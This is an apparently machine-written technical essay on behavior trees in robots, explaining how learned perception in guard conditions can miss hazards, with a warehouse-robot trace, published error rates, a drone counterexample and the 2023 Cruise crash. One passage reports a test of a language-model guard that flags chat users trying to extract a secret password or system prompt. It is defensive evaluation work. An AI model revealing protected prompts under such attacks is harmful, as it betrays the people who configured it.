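# Learned perception in behavior tree condition nodes and the failure of safety guards

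## Behavior trees, guards and the two kinds of detector error

A behavior tree is a control structure that chooses, at a regular rate, which task a robot or software agent carries out next. Game developers devised it for non-player characters, and roboticists have since adopted it for manipulators, heavy trucks and underwater vehicles. The tree checks conditions in a fixed order, and designers commonly put a safety check before the ordinary task, so the robot stops or retreats if the check calls for it and otherwise carries out the task. Some of these checks need only a direct measurement, such as a battery level or a leak sensor reading. Others depend on recognizing something in the surroundings, such as a person in the robot's way, and often use a trained model that processes camera images. Such a model sometimes raises a false alarm, which makes the robot stop unnecessarily, and sometimes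 misses a hazard, which leaves the safety branch unused while the rest of the tree runs as its designer intended.

### Ticks, statuses and shared memory

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) give the standard description of behavior trees in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. A tree has a root at the top, control flow nodes in the middle and execution nodes at the leaves. The root sends out a signal, the tick, at a fixed frequency, and a node executes only if a tick reaches it. Every ticked node immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success, Failure, or Running if its work is still under way. The designer sets the frequency. For underwater vehicles, Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018) write in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* that this choice depends on how fast the system has to react and how much computing power it has.

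Behavior trees mainly use two control flow nodes, Sequence and Fallback. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns Failure or Running, and returns that status to its parent. It returns Success only if all its children succeed. A Fallback, which some libraries call a selector, ticks its children from left to right until one returns Success or Running, and returns that status. It returns Failure only if all its children fail. Sequence works like "and" with early exit in programming, and Fallback like "or". Parallel nodes tick all their children, and decorators change the status of a single child, for instance by swapping Success and Failure.

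The leaves are actions and conditions. An action issues a command, such as driving to a waypoint, and returns Running until it finishes or fails. A condition tests a proposition and returns Success if it holds and Failure if it does not, but never Running. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) includes this rule in its formal definition. Its code for a condition contains an assertion that the response is Success or Failure, since a check should take a negligible part of the tick. A condition has no third status for uncertainty, so the node must return Success or Failure even when the output of the model behind it is uncertain.

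A safety check protects the robot only if the tree keeps repeating it. In the textbook version, Sequence and Fallback start again from the leftmost child on every tick, so they re-evaluate a condition on the left even while an action to its right is Running. Variants with memory resume at the child that was running and skip the earlier ones. A comparison of terms by Ghiorzi and colleagues shows that the textbook's Sequence and Fallback correspond to ReactiveSequence and ReactiveFallback in BehaviorTree.CPP, a popular C++ library, while the library's plain Sequence and Fallback are the variants with memory. ROS's *BT::FallbackNode Class Reference* confirms that the plain Fallback does not tick earlier children again once a child returns Running. A designer who copies a textbook diagram into that library under the same names may get a robot that checks for people once, at the start of a drive,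 and not again until the drive ends. The trees below use the reactive kind.

Most practical implementations add a blackboard, a memory that all nodes of the tree share. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the blackboard, which holds what the tree has stored, from the environment, which can change without the tree's involvement. Often a detector running as a separate process writes its latest result to the blackboard, and the condition node reads it from there. According to *BehaVerify* (2026), which describes a verification tool for such trees, the blackboard can change between the steps of a single tick, so two conditions in the same tick could read different values. The glossary of the Python library py-trees, *Terminology*, describes the usual precaution, which is to collect incoming data before the rest of the tree runs so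 that all later nodes use the same data. This precaution does not make the data newer. If the detector writes twice a second, a tree that ticks twenty times a second reads each result about ten times.

### One robot, two guards

An example is a robot that carries goods along warehouse aisles where people also walk. It has a forward camera and a detector trained to recognize people. Its behavior tree has two actions. Drive follows the route, and Stop brakes and then holds the robot still. Stop is the safety branch, simplified here to a single node. A real safety branch might be a subtree that also sounds a horn or backs the robot away.

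A condition is a guard if its answer decides whether the safety branch or the normal task runs. Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022), in *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, describe conditions in general in much this way, as guard checks that normally stand before the nodes that carry out tasks. The designer of the warehouse robot can write the guard in either of two forms. The first runs the safety branch only when the detector reports a hazard, which makes it an alarm guard:

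`Fallback[ Sequence[ PersonNear?, Stop ], Drive ]`

Suppose someone steps into the aisle and the detector finds them. The next tick then goes as follows.

1. The Fallback at the root ticks its first child, the Sequence.
2. The Sequence ticks PersonNear?, which returns Success.
3. The Sequence moves on to Stop, which starts braking and returns Running.
4. The Sequence returns Running. The Fallback does the same without ticking Drive, and halts Drive if it was still active from an earlier tick.

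When the aisle is empty and the detector is correct, PersonNear? returns Failure, so the Sequence returns Failure without reaching Stop, and the Fallback ticks Drive. Colledanchise and Ögren use the same structure for the game Pac-Man, where the character performs the action Avoid Ghosts if the condition Ghost Close is true and otherwise eats pills.

The second form is a permission guard, which runs the normal task only when the detector confirms that there is no hazard:

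`Fallback[ Sequence[ PathConfirmedClear?, Drive ], Stop ]`

In this tree, a tick in an empty aisle reaches PathConfirmedClear? first. That condition returns Success, the Sequence ticks Drive, Drive returns Running, and that status travels up to the root. When a person is in the way and the model detects them, PathConfirmedClear? returns Failure, the Sequence fails at once, and the Fallback ticks its second child, Stop. The textbook also uses this structure for a mobile manipulator that moves towards its goal only as long as the condition "collision free trajectory exists" holds.

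The two trees also behave differently if Stop fails, even when perception is correct. If Stop returns Failure in the first tree, say because the brake controller reports a fault, the Sequence fails and the Fallback ticks Drive with a person in front of the robot. In the second tree Stop comes last, so its failure goes to the root and nothing else starts. For the rest of the argument, we assume that Stop never returns Failure.

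Both forms are appealing because they are modular. In a finite state machine, the older way to switch between tasks, every transition is a one-way jump, and adding or removing a state means revisiting the transitions. A behavior tree returns control to the parent node after every tick, so an engineer can put a guard above an existing task without changing the task. Sprague and colleagues argue explicitly that, in their vehicles, a well-tested safety behavior stays the same however much detail is added to the mission subtree. This is true of the tree's structure, but it does not show that the guard's output is correct.

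### The property and the estimate

Let x be the full state of the world, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of people. Let h(x) be 1 if the property that matters holds and 0 if it does not. For PersonNear?, h(x) = 1 might mean that a person is within the robot's braking distance plus a margin. The robot never has x, only an observation o, such as one camera image. The trained model uses o to compute g(o), an estimate of h(x) that is also 1 or 0, and the guard acts on this estimate.

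Work on perception and control makes the same separation. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a perception module turns an observation of the true state into an estimated state, and the controller receives only the estimate. In one example, a rule-based controller has to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. It keeps the angle within the safe range if perception is perfect, but image noise, reduced image resolution and the network's limited capacity make perception errors inevitable. The design goal is therefore to avoid the errors that carry high risk. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) likewise starts from the fact that most autonomous systems cannot obtain their state directly. Notation varies between papers, and this one uses h for the perception module and g for the controller.

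The mathematical theory of behavior trees mostly omits this step. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, define a node's return status as a function r(x) of the system state, which divides the state space into Success, Failure and Running regions. For a condition, this assumes that the node returns h(x), which may be close enough when the measurement is direct and accurate. A learned condition, which is a condition node that gets its answer from a trained model, returns g(o) instead. Sensor noise can produce different observations of the same x, and therefore different answers.

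Some working systems use such conditions. In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025), condition nodes check whether a step of a chemistry task succeeded before the robot moves to the next one. The nodes combine the outputs of pre-trained models, one for each type of sensor data.

### Misses and false alarms

The usual vocabulary for classifier errors, false positive and false negative, depends on how someone phrased the proposition. For safety it is clearer to define errors by what happens to the safety branch. A miss occurs when a hazard is present and the guard does not select the safety branch. A false alarm occurs when no hazard is present and the guard selects it. For the warehouse robot:

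| Guard's answer | Person in the way | Nobody in the way |
|---|---|---|
| PersonNear? returns Success | Stop runs: correct | Stop runs: false alarm (false positive) |
| PersonNear? returns Failure | Drive runs: **miss (false negative)** | Drive runs: correct |
| PathConfirmedClear? returns Success | Drive runs: **miss (false positive)** | Drive runs: correct |
| PathConfirmedClear? returns Failure | Stop runs: correct | Stop runs: false alarm (false negative) |

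The dangerous error is thus a false negative for PersonNear? and a false positive for PathConfirmedClear?. Written as probabilities, with a subscript for each condition, the two miss rates are

P( g_near(o) = 0 | h_near(x) = 1 ) for the alarm guard, and

P( g_clear(o) = 1 | h_clear(x) = 0 ) for the permission guard.

In a model's test report, recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. For a person detector in an alarm guard, recall is one minus the guard's miss rate, provided that the test images resemble the warehouse. For a clear-path classifier in a permission guard, recall is how often the robot is allowed to drive when the path is clear, and the guard's miss rate is the classifier's false positive rate. An engineer who tunes both models for high recall, believing this is the cautious choice, may make the permission guard more dangerous.

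Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either kind of error. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, 50 show a person in the robot's way. A detector that misses 10 of the 50 and raises 5 false alarms is right on 985 images, so its accuracy is 98.5% but its miss rate is 20%. People are in the way for a small part of the robot's working day, so the images that determine the miss rate are a small part of any test set that reflects that day.

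The permission guard's shape alone does not make it safer. If the designer builds PathConfirmedClear? by putting an inverting decorator on PersonNear?, the two trees drive and stop on the same images, with the same misses. The trees behave differently if the two conditions use different models, or when perception output is missing or uncertain and the node still has to return a result.

### Learned policies under the guard

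Drive can be a learned controller instead of a hand-written one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward, and the result is called a policy. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers combine reinforcement learning with behavior trees. Reinforcement learning can find near-optimal controllers, but it has difficulty with rare rewards, long tasks and safe exploration. A behavior tree supplies the designer's knowledge of the task and splits the task into smaller problems that a program can learn one at a time. The tree's action leaves then run the learned policies.

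Their test environment closely resembles the running example. A small mobile manipulator collects and delivers items in a simulated warehouse while a larger forklift, whose dynamics are unknown to the robot, moves about. Learned policies control the robot's moving, grasping and placing. The condition "Safe (from Forklift)" comes before all of these policies in the tree. If it returns Failure, the whole tree returns Failure and triggers an emergency stop. This condition is a permission guard in the terms used above, and Rietz and colleagues, like Sprague and Ögren, define its result on the true state x.

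The hand-written guard is meant to bound a policy that nobody fully trusts. Sprague and Ögren use the same arrangement when they place a safety condition and an emergency subtree above a learned subtree. This arrangement assumes that the guard is more dependable than the policy. If a detector computes the guard's result from camera images, one trained model is bounding another, and the policy in Drive controls the robot for as long as the detector misses a person in the robot's path.

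## Classifiers and vision-language models used as condition nodes

Engineers use learned conditions when no simple sensor measures the relevant property. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a bottle of apple juice but grasps the orange juice instead. The gripper is closed and the force sensor registers a load, so both measurements indicate success, and only a camera image shows the mistake. The warehouse robot has a similar problem, since a bumper switch would register a person only on contact.

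A condition node usually needs extra code to convert a model's raw output into Success or Failure. An object detector, for example, produces boxes with scores, and a language model produces text or probabilities over possible texts. Published systems handle this conversion in three main ways.

### Detectors that write to the blackboard

In the simplest design, the condition node applies a rule to the detector's latest results on the blackboard. For the warehouse robot, the rule might be:

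`PersonNear? = any detection with class "person", score ≥ 0.5 and distance < 4 m`

Comparing a few stored numbers takes almost no time, so the node easily finishes within a tick. The two thresholds, which the designer chooses, affect the guard's errors as much as the detector does.

*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) uses this pattern in an agent that inspects bus stops. Kelley built the agent with Dendron, his Python library for behavior trees that contain language models. A user types in the kinds of object to look for, and YOLO-World, a detector that accepts free-text class names, searches each image for them. It writes the class, box and confidence of every detection to the blackboard. A condition that takes little compute then checks whether the latest image has any detections. If it does, the tree builds a prompt from them and sends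 it with the annotated image to ViP-LLaVA, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. ViP-LLaVA then outputs whether the site needs maintenance. If YOLO-World detects nothing, the tree treats the scene as clean, so an image of a smashed shelter that YOLO-World misses is never sent to ViP-LLaVA.

Sliwowski and Lee instead train ConditionNET, a compact classifier with about 30 million parameters. Given one camera frame and a short description of an action, it classifies the frame as showing the action's precondition, its effect, or neither. The behavior tree supplies the phase the action should be in, and a frame counts as anomalous if its class doesn't match that phase. To reduce false alarms, the monitor waits for eight consecutive anomalous frames and suspends detection during the core of an action, such as the pouring itself, when images are ambiguous. In one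 run, a person pulled the robot's arm during pouring and caused a spill. The classifier's output changed at the time of the incident, but the system didn't report the anomaly until the tree indicated that the pour should be finished.

### Questions put to a vision-language model

A vision-language model lets the designer write the condition as a sentence. Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, tried this with a humanoid robot that clears cups from a café table. OpenAI's GPT-4o first generates the tree from the user's instruction, including free-text conditions such as "cup contains liquid". When the robot reaches such a condition, a node called VisualCheck puts the text into a fixed prompt and adds an image from the robot's camera. The prompt requests Yes or No, with a one-sentence reason, in a structured format that a program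 can read. VisualCheck returns Success if the answer is Yes. A second node, GoalCheck, drives the robot to a named place before the check so that, for example, the camera faces the table when the robot checks whether the table is clear.

Vision-language models can also propose conditions that the designer forgot. Ahmad, Styrud and Krueger (2024), in *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees*, give GPT-4 the planned tree, the available skills and images of the scene before the robot moves. If a small object sits in the hole where the robot should insert a peg, the model proposes the precondition "hole free", and a planner rebuilds the tree so that it checks this condition before the insertion.

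The new condition still needs perception to evaluate it. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to check preconditions before each skill and postconditions after it. The model receives two camera views, a log of past actions and a scene graph, which records how the objects are arranged. The detector Grounding DINO and the segmentation model SAM2 supply the data for the scene graph. If a precondition does not hold, the planner adds steps to satisfy it. If a postcondition does not hold, the check returns Failure and the tree tries again.

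Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, apply the same idea to a two-armed robot that rehearses making a smoothie with replica fruit. For a condition such as IsStrawberryInBlender, a vision-language model compares images from before and after the last action and returns a binary judgement. The tree allows three attempts and then notifies a staff member.

Free-text replies create another problem because they may fit neither Success nor Failure. *MYOPIA* (2026) examines vision-language models that classify images by answering a series of questions arranged in a tree. Its most lenient parser accepts number words, synonyms and explicit yes-or-no phrasing, but leaves refusals and hedged replies unresolved. A condition node must still return a status for these replies. If the code behind PersonNear? tests only whether the answer equals "Yes", the node returns Failure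 for "I can't tell from this image", and the robot keeps driving.

### Fixed answers and surface form competition

Dendron's CompletionCondition avoids free text by letting the designer list the permitted answers in advance. The node appends each answer in turn to the same prompt and runs the language model once on the whole batch to obtain the probability of each. It then picks the most probable answer, and a success function s, which the designer also writes, maps that answer to a status:

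a* = the answer a in the list with the highest P(a | prompt), and status = s(a*).

Kelley's chat agent uses a condition node that prompts a language model to recognize the end of a conversation. The prompt contains the user's last words and the question "Is the user saying Goodbye?" The model may answer only "yes" or "no", and the node returns Success for "yes". The same node recognizes "peace out!" and, with a multilingual model, "¡Hasta luego!", farewells that a hand-written list could easily omit.

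The weakness is that a language model spreads its probability over every wording of an answer, including wordings that are not on the list. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition. In their example, which Kelley repeats, the permitted answers include "computer" but not "PC". The model assigns so much probability to "PC" that "computer" scores lower than a wrong answer.

The same could happen in a guard. Suppose a node queries the model about what is in the aisle and allows only the answers "person", which maps to Success, and "pallet", which maps to Failure. The model assigns 0.20 to "person", 0.25 to "worker", 0.10 to "man" and 0.30 to "pallet". The words for a human being total 0.55, but "pallet" is more probable than "person", so the node returns Failure and the tree ticks Drive. Adding "worker" and "man" to the list would not help, because "pallet" would still be the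 most probable single answer. The designer would also have to add up the probabilities of all answers that map to the same status. In Kelley's experience, a careful choice of answers and success function avoids the problem.

Kelley also tests this kind of node as a real guard. The system prompt of a chat model contains a secret password, and a CompletionCondition checks whether the user is trying to obtain the password or the prompt. If so, the tree runs a handler for unsafe input, and otherwise the chat model replies as usual. This is an alarm guard in the terms used here. On 120 attack queries, six small open models kept the secret 23% to 80% of the time without the guard and 96% to 100% of the time with it, when each model classified its own queries.

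These figures count only attacks, so a guard that answered "yes" to every query could score just as well. One model that reached 100%, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was hardly better than chance at separating attacks from harmless queries. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.54, compared with about 0.5 for guessing on such a balanced set. It may therefore have reached 100% largely because it also flagged harmless queries. Kelley then put the best classifier, with an area of 0.98, in front of the other five models. Four of them kept the secret in at least 96% of attacks, but the fifth did so in only 56%, which he leaves for future work to explain.

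### Delay

Behavior trees assume nodes that return quickly. In the execution model in *BehaVerify*, every node returns instantly, and a node waiting for a long calculation returns Running so that it does not block the tree. A condition node cannot do this because it has no Running status.

Sliwowski and Lee timed three models on batches of six actions. ConditionNET took 21 milliseconds, the three-billion-parameter vision-language model Flamingo3B took 1.5 seconds, and ChatGPT-4 took 14.1 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot would travel about 3 centimetres, 2.2 metres and 21 metres in those times. Kelley's inspection tree needs up to a minute per image on a single consumer graphics card. These timings are at least a year and a half old, but *ReAP* (2026) still finds that many vision-based monitors rely on models with billions of parameters and need much more computation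 than light monitors that run at every step.

One way to fit a slow model into a tree is to have the condition wait for the model's answer, but this blocks the whole tick, and the robot may keep carrying out its last command in the meantime.

Another option is to put the model call in an action node, which may return Running, and to test the result in a condition after it. Wake and colleagues' VisualCheck expands into such a pair. This suits a robot that stands at a table, but it works badly in an alarm guard:

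`Fallback[ Sequence[ AskModel, PersonNear?, Stop ], Drive ]`

While AskModel is Running, the Sequence and the Fallback return Running too, so the tree ticks neither Stop nor Drive. When the answer arrives and the aisle is clear, the tree ticks Drive once, then starts AskModel again on the next tick. At 20 ticks per second with a 1.5-second delay, Drive would run on about one tick in thirty.

The remaining option is for the condition to read the latest answer from the blackboard, which is immediate, but the answer may be out of date. If each query takes d seconds and the next one starts with a fresh image as soon as the last one ends, an answer is already d seconds old when it arrives and almost 2d seconds old when the next one replaces it. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the guard may be acting on a scene from almost three seconds ago, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will have travelled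 almost 4.5 metres since then.

### What the binary status leaves out

PersonNear? may return Failure because a sharp image from 50 milliseconds ago shows an empty aisle. It may also return Failure when the detector finds a person with a score of 0.48, just under the threshold, when the image is three seconds old, or when a stack of pallets blocks half the view. The parent node receives the same Failure in every case, and the robot drives.

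A tree can keep some of this information elsewhere. Detectors usually provide a score, and Dendron can write the probabilities of a CompletionCondition's answers to the blackboard, where other nodes can read them. Free-text replies are harder to use this way. Kelley notes that when a prompt asks the model for a numerical confidence, the numbers tend to be round and consistently very high, with no clear connection to how often the model is right. The reason given with an answer can be more informative. In one of Wake and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o returned "No" for a cup and explained that it appeared empty except for some residue at the bottom. The tree used only the "No" and not the mention of residue, even though a stained cup confused the model in other runs.

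The detector can easily record the age of an observation by storing a time with each result, but a bare true-or-false flag does not include it. It is harder to determine whether the hazard was in view at all. "No person detected" may describe an empty aisle or the visible half of an occupied one, and Suzuki and colleagues name occluded and visually ambiguous conditions as the limit of their checks. GoalCheck moves the robot to a better viewpoint, which a guard that runs many times a second during a drive cannot do.

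### Published error rates

Few publications report misses and false alarms separately. Those that do mostly study whether a robot's task has failed, so a miss here is a failure that the check does not report. Besides the systems above, the table includes Sentinel, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) evaluates. Sentinel monitors a learned robot policy with a slow vision-language model and a fast detector, and reports a failure if either one does.

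| Check | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley: does a bus stop need maintenance? | 16% | 1.5% |
| Wake and colleagues: does the cup contain liquid? | 0 of 10 full cups | 2 of 10 empty cups |
| Ahmad and colleagues (2024): will the plan fail? (simulation) | 0 of 40 trials | no failure-free trials reported |
| Ahmad and colleagues (2025): has a step failed? (real robot) | 0 of 160 trials | 0 of 30 runs |
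| Sentinel: has the learned policy failed? | 4% | 14% |
| Suzuki and colleagues: did the action work? | not measured | not measured |

The results with zero misses do not rule out a substantial miss rate, because they come from few independent cases. If a check misses nothing in ten independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The 160 trials from 2025 repeat 16 prerecorded failures ten times each. If they are counted as 16 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%.

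It is also unclear how much of this success comes from vision. In the 2024 simulations, a language model without images did just as well in three of the four scenarios. In the 2025 framework, removing images lowered the success rate only from 100% to 95%, because the model could still use the scene graph. Ahmad and colleagues note that the scene graph is not always accurate.

Staged failures may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. *FailBench* (2026) notes that most related work creates failures deliberately, for instance by disturbing a successful movement or pairing an unchanged recording with a different instruction. It assembles 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources to test vision-language models more broadly. *ReAP* cites recent evidence that these models still struggle with small visual differences between success and failure.

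Kelley's figures come from a test on about 300 images. The evaluation skips images in which YOLO-World found nothing, so the 16% excludes the detector's complete misses. The balance between false alarms and misses is also the reverse of what a safety guard needs. Transit officials told Kelley they prefer few false alarms, because each one sends out a repair crew.

Sliwowski and Lee report that ConditionNET has a recall of 0.89 on one dataset and 0.97 on another. Each recall equals the model's accuracy on that dataset, which always happens when recall is averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size. If they calculated recall this way, readers cannot work out the miss rate from these numbers.

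The two errors also differ in how much they harm performance. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) deliberately corrupted a success detector's output at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, the robot's performance did not suffer. At higher rates, false reports of success harmed performance drastically, probably because the system moved on to the next command too early, while false reports of failure harmed it moderately. Each check was corrupted independently, so a wrong "not finished" had a good chance of being corrected at the next one. That chance would be lower with a detector that kept misclassifying the same scene.

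Suzuki and colleagues describe the same asymmetry. A false Failure wastes at most the remaining attempts, but nothing limits the damage from a false Success. Their robot inserted a strawberry in 3 of 10 attempts, from which they calculate a 66% chance of success within three attempts. This assumes a perfect check. If the check wrongly passed one failed attempt in ten, the tree would move on without the strawberry in place in about 14% of runs.

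Nearly all of these systems check task progress. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions that test, for example, whether the gripper has reached its pose or holds an object, and the laboratory robot checks each step of a chemistry task. The exception is Kelley's password guard, which protects a secret in a chat program. None of the evaluations measures how often a learned condition misses a person in a moving robot's path.

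Progress checks are easier to get right than the warehouse guard, which has to be correct throughout the drive. They run at moments the designer chooses, often with the robot at rest and the camera pointed at the right object, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. In their 2025 framework, Ahmad and colleagues check conditions before and after each skill and list conditions that must hold during a skill as future work.

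## How a missed detection disables a safety branch

A person stands still in a warehouse aisle, and the robot with the alarm guard drives towards them:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ PersonNear?, Stop ], Drive ]`

As before, PersonNear? requires a detection with a score of at least 0.5 within 4 metres. The tree ticks 20 times a second, and the detector writes a result twice a second. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, or 7.5 centimetres per tick, and needs 1.2 metres to stop. The trace below uses invented scores and starts as the person comes within 4 metres.

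| Ticks | Distance at first tick | Person's score | PersonNear? | Sequence | Stop | Drive | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4.0 m | 0.31 | Failure | Failure | not ticked | Running | Running |
| 11–20 | 3.25 m | 0.22 | Failure | Failure | not ticked | Running | Running |
| 21–30 | 2.5 m | 0.38 | Failure | Failure | not ticked | Running | Running |
| 31–40 | 1.75 m | 0.44 | Failure | Failure | not ticked | Running | Running |
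| 41 onwards | 1.0 m | 0.71 | Success | Running | Running | not ticked | Running |

The detector finds the person on its fifth result, and Stop starts 20 centimetres too late to prevent the collision.

The tree's execution followed the rules of behavior trees on the first 40 ticks. PersonNear? returned one of its two permitted statuses, the Sequence and the Fallback handled it correctly, and Drive returned Running because the wheels were turning and the route was open. Every node would have returned the same status in an empty aisle.

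This follows because the statuses in a tree on any tick depend only on what the leaves return. For this tree, the full set of statuses is a function T(g(o), d), where g(o) is the guard's output and d is the status of Drive. The true state of the aisle, h(x), is not an input to T, so if g(o) = 0 and d = Running, the log is the same whether h(x) is 0 or 1. The permission guard has the same problem. If PathConfirmedClear? wrongly returns Success, the Sequence ticks Drive and the tick never reaches Stop.

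The log changes at tick 41, but only to what it would show if the person had just stepped out from behind a rack one metre ahead of the robot. An engineer with only the node statuses could easily conclude that the guard worked and the person was careless.

More detailed logs help to some extent. PyTrees' *Tutorials*, for the Python library py-trees, describe tools for watching both the tree and its blackboard. In their example, a node stores the full battery message along with a flag, battery_low_warning, and the guard reads only the flag. An engineer who doubts the flag can compare it with the stored battery percentage. For PersonNear?, the comparable raw data is the camera image. If the blackboard keeps low-scoring detections, the 0.31 score would at least be a clue. If the detector produced no box at all, someone would have to look at the recorded images to find the miss.

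### Why a later fallback does not help

Suppose the designer adds a last resort to the tree:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ PersonNear?, Stop ], Drive, CallOperator ]`

If a wheel jams, Drive returns Failure, and the Fallback ticks CallOperator on the same tick. Fallback nodes exist to handle such failures, but the last child runs only if the children to its left return Failure. During a missed detection, Drive returns Running, so the Fallback also returns Running and never reaches CallOperator. Replacing CallOperator with an emergency stop would not help, since the stop would run only after Drive failed, perhaps because the person's body had blocked the wheels.

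Failure is hard to handle because its meaning depends on the node that returns it. An action's Failure usually calls for a response, but PersonNear? normally returns Failure for most of the working day. A tree that treated every Failure from PersonNear? as a fault would stop the robot in every empty aisle. A decorator that repeats the check after a Failure would also be active in every empty aisle, and it would reread the old result until the detector wrote a new one.

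### Four causes of the same collision

A person standing in the aisle sees only that the robot does not stop. At least four faults can cause this, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Latest result on the blackboard | PersonNear? in the log | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misclassifies the person | recent but wrong | Failure | the model or its threshold |
| The hazard is outside the model's classes | recent and correct: no person | Failure | the choice of property to check |
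| The stored answer is stale | correct when written, now out of date | Failure | the supply of data |
| The tick never reaches the guard | possibly a correct detection | no status | the tree |

A hazard may fall outside the model's classes, as when a driverless forklift reverses into the aisle and the model detects only people. The detector then correctly reports that no person is present. It can have excellent recall on a test set in which only people are labelled, and more training on the same labels would not make it report forklifts. The designer wrote a condition that checks whether a person is near, but the guard needs to check whether anything is in the robot's way.

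A result can go stale without any error by the model. If the detector's process crashes while the aisle is empty, its last result stays on the blackboard, and PersonNear? keeps returning Failure 20 times a second, whoever walks in front of the robot. Whether missing data stops the tick before it reaches the guard depends on where the node that collects the data sits. In the PyTrees tutorials' tree, the battery node sits next to the task branch under a Parallel node, so the tick reaches the guard even if no data comes in. According to PyTrees, the battery node blocks the rest of the tree in that case, but that would be true in a Sequence. The guard reads whatever value the flag has. In the tutorials' diagram of the tree, which a user can draw without a robot running, the flag is already False, meaning no warning.

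A log that records which nodes were not ticked shows when the tick never reached the guard. The other three causes all appear in the log as the same Failure.

### The drone that does not land

*BehaVerify* contains a worked case of a guard that the tick never reaches. The tool recreates a drone example published with another verifier, BT2Fiacre, as closely as the differences between the two tools allow. It then checks a property that the original specification did not cover. Whenever the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing node Land1 must be active too:

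Main active ⟹ ( battery = critical ⟹ Land1 active )

The property is false, as the counterexample below shows. The tree uses nodes with memory. One of these is Seq1, whose children include Sel1, which contains the battery checks, and Sel2, which can keep running over several ticks.

1. The battery becomes low, though not yet critical, and the drone begins a navigation task under Sel2, which returns Running.
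2. Seq1 stores Sel2 as the child to resume.
3. Between two ticks, the battery level falls from low to critical.
4. On the next tick, Seq1 goes straight to Sel2. The tick skips the battery checks under Sel1, and Land1 keeps the status "invalid", which the tool gives to any node that has not returned during the tick.

The drone continues its navigation task with a critical battery because the tick does not reach the battery checks. The battery level in this model is an exact value, so the checks would read it correctly if they ran. The fault therefore has to be repaired in the tree, not with a better gauge or, in a warehouse robot with the same fault, a better detector. *BehaVerify* also presents a second version of the drone, which keeps its state on the blackboard instead of in nodes with memory, but gives no battery result for it.

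Avoiding memory does not rule out this kind of fault, because a branch further to the left can also take the tick. *BehaVerify* recreates a Mars rover whose specification requires it to hibernate during a storm, and the specification turns out to be false because low power takes priority over hibernation. The same thing happens in a warehouse robot if its designer puts charging first:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ BatteryLow?, DriveToCharger ], Sequence[ PersonNear?, Stop ], Drive ]`

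All these nodes are reactive. Once the battery is low, DriveToCharger returns Running on every tick, so the root never ticks PersonNear? and the robot drives all the way to the charger without checking for people. Swapping the two Sequences solves the problem.

### The Cruise collision

A wrong classification triggered the wrong safety response in a driverless Cruise taxi during an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

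Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the second movement to the car's collision detection subsystem. When this software detects an impact, it makes the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it is, depending on who or what was involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. The subsystem classified this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still.

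In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the engineering firm Exponent traced the error to tracking data from just before the impact, which the subsystem used to locate it. The car's own body largely hid the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. Only her raised leg was visible, and it pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It ranked a side impact as less severe than a frontal one and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed by keeping the software from accepting the car's position as a stopping place, although the car was already in the outermost lane.

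No published record shows that the car used a behavior tree, and the public version of Exponent's analysis, which has parts blacked out, does not establish whether the collision classifier was a trained model. The choice it made can still be written in the same form as a guard:

`Fallback[ Sequence[ FrontalImpact?, StayStopped ], PullOver ]`

If the condition node wrongly reports that there was no frontal impact, the tree goes straight to PullOver. Pulling over was itself a safety maneuver, intended to get the car out of traffic, and the car carried it out as designed. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

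The car finally stopped because of a simpler measurement, wheel rotation. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other three. Almost six seconds after the impact, this discrepancy put the car into a degraded state, and it braked to a halt. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres). In a behavior tree, detecting the discrepancy would correspond to Drive returning Failure, and here too the signal came only after the damage had begun. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

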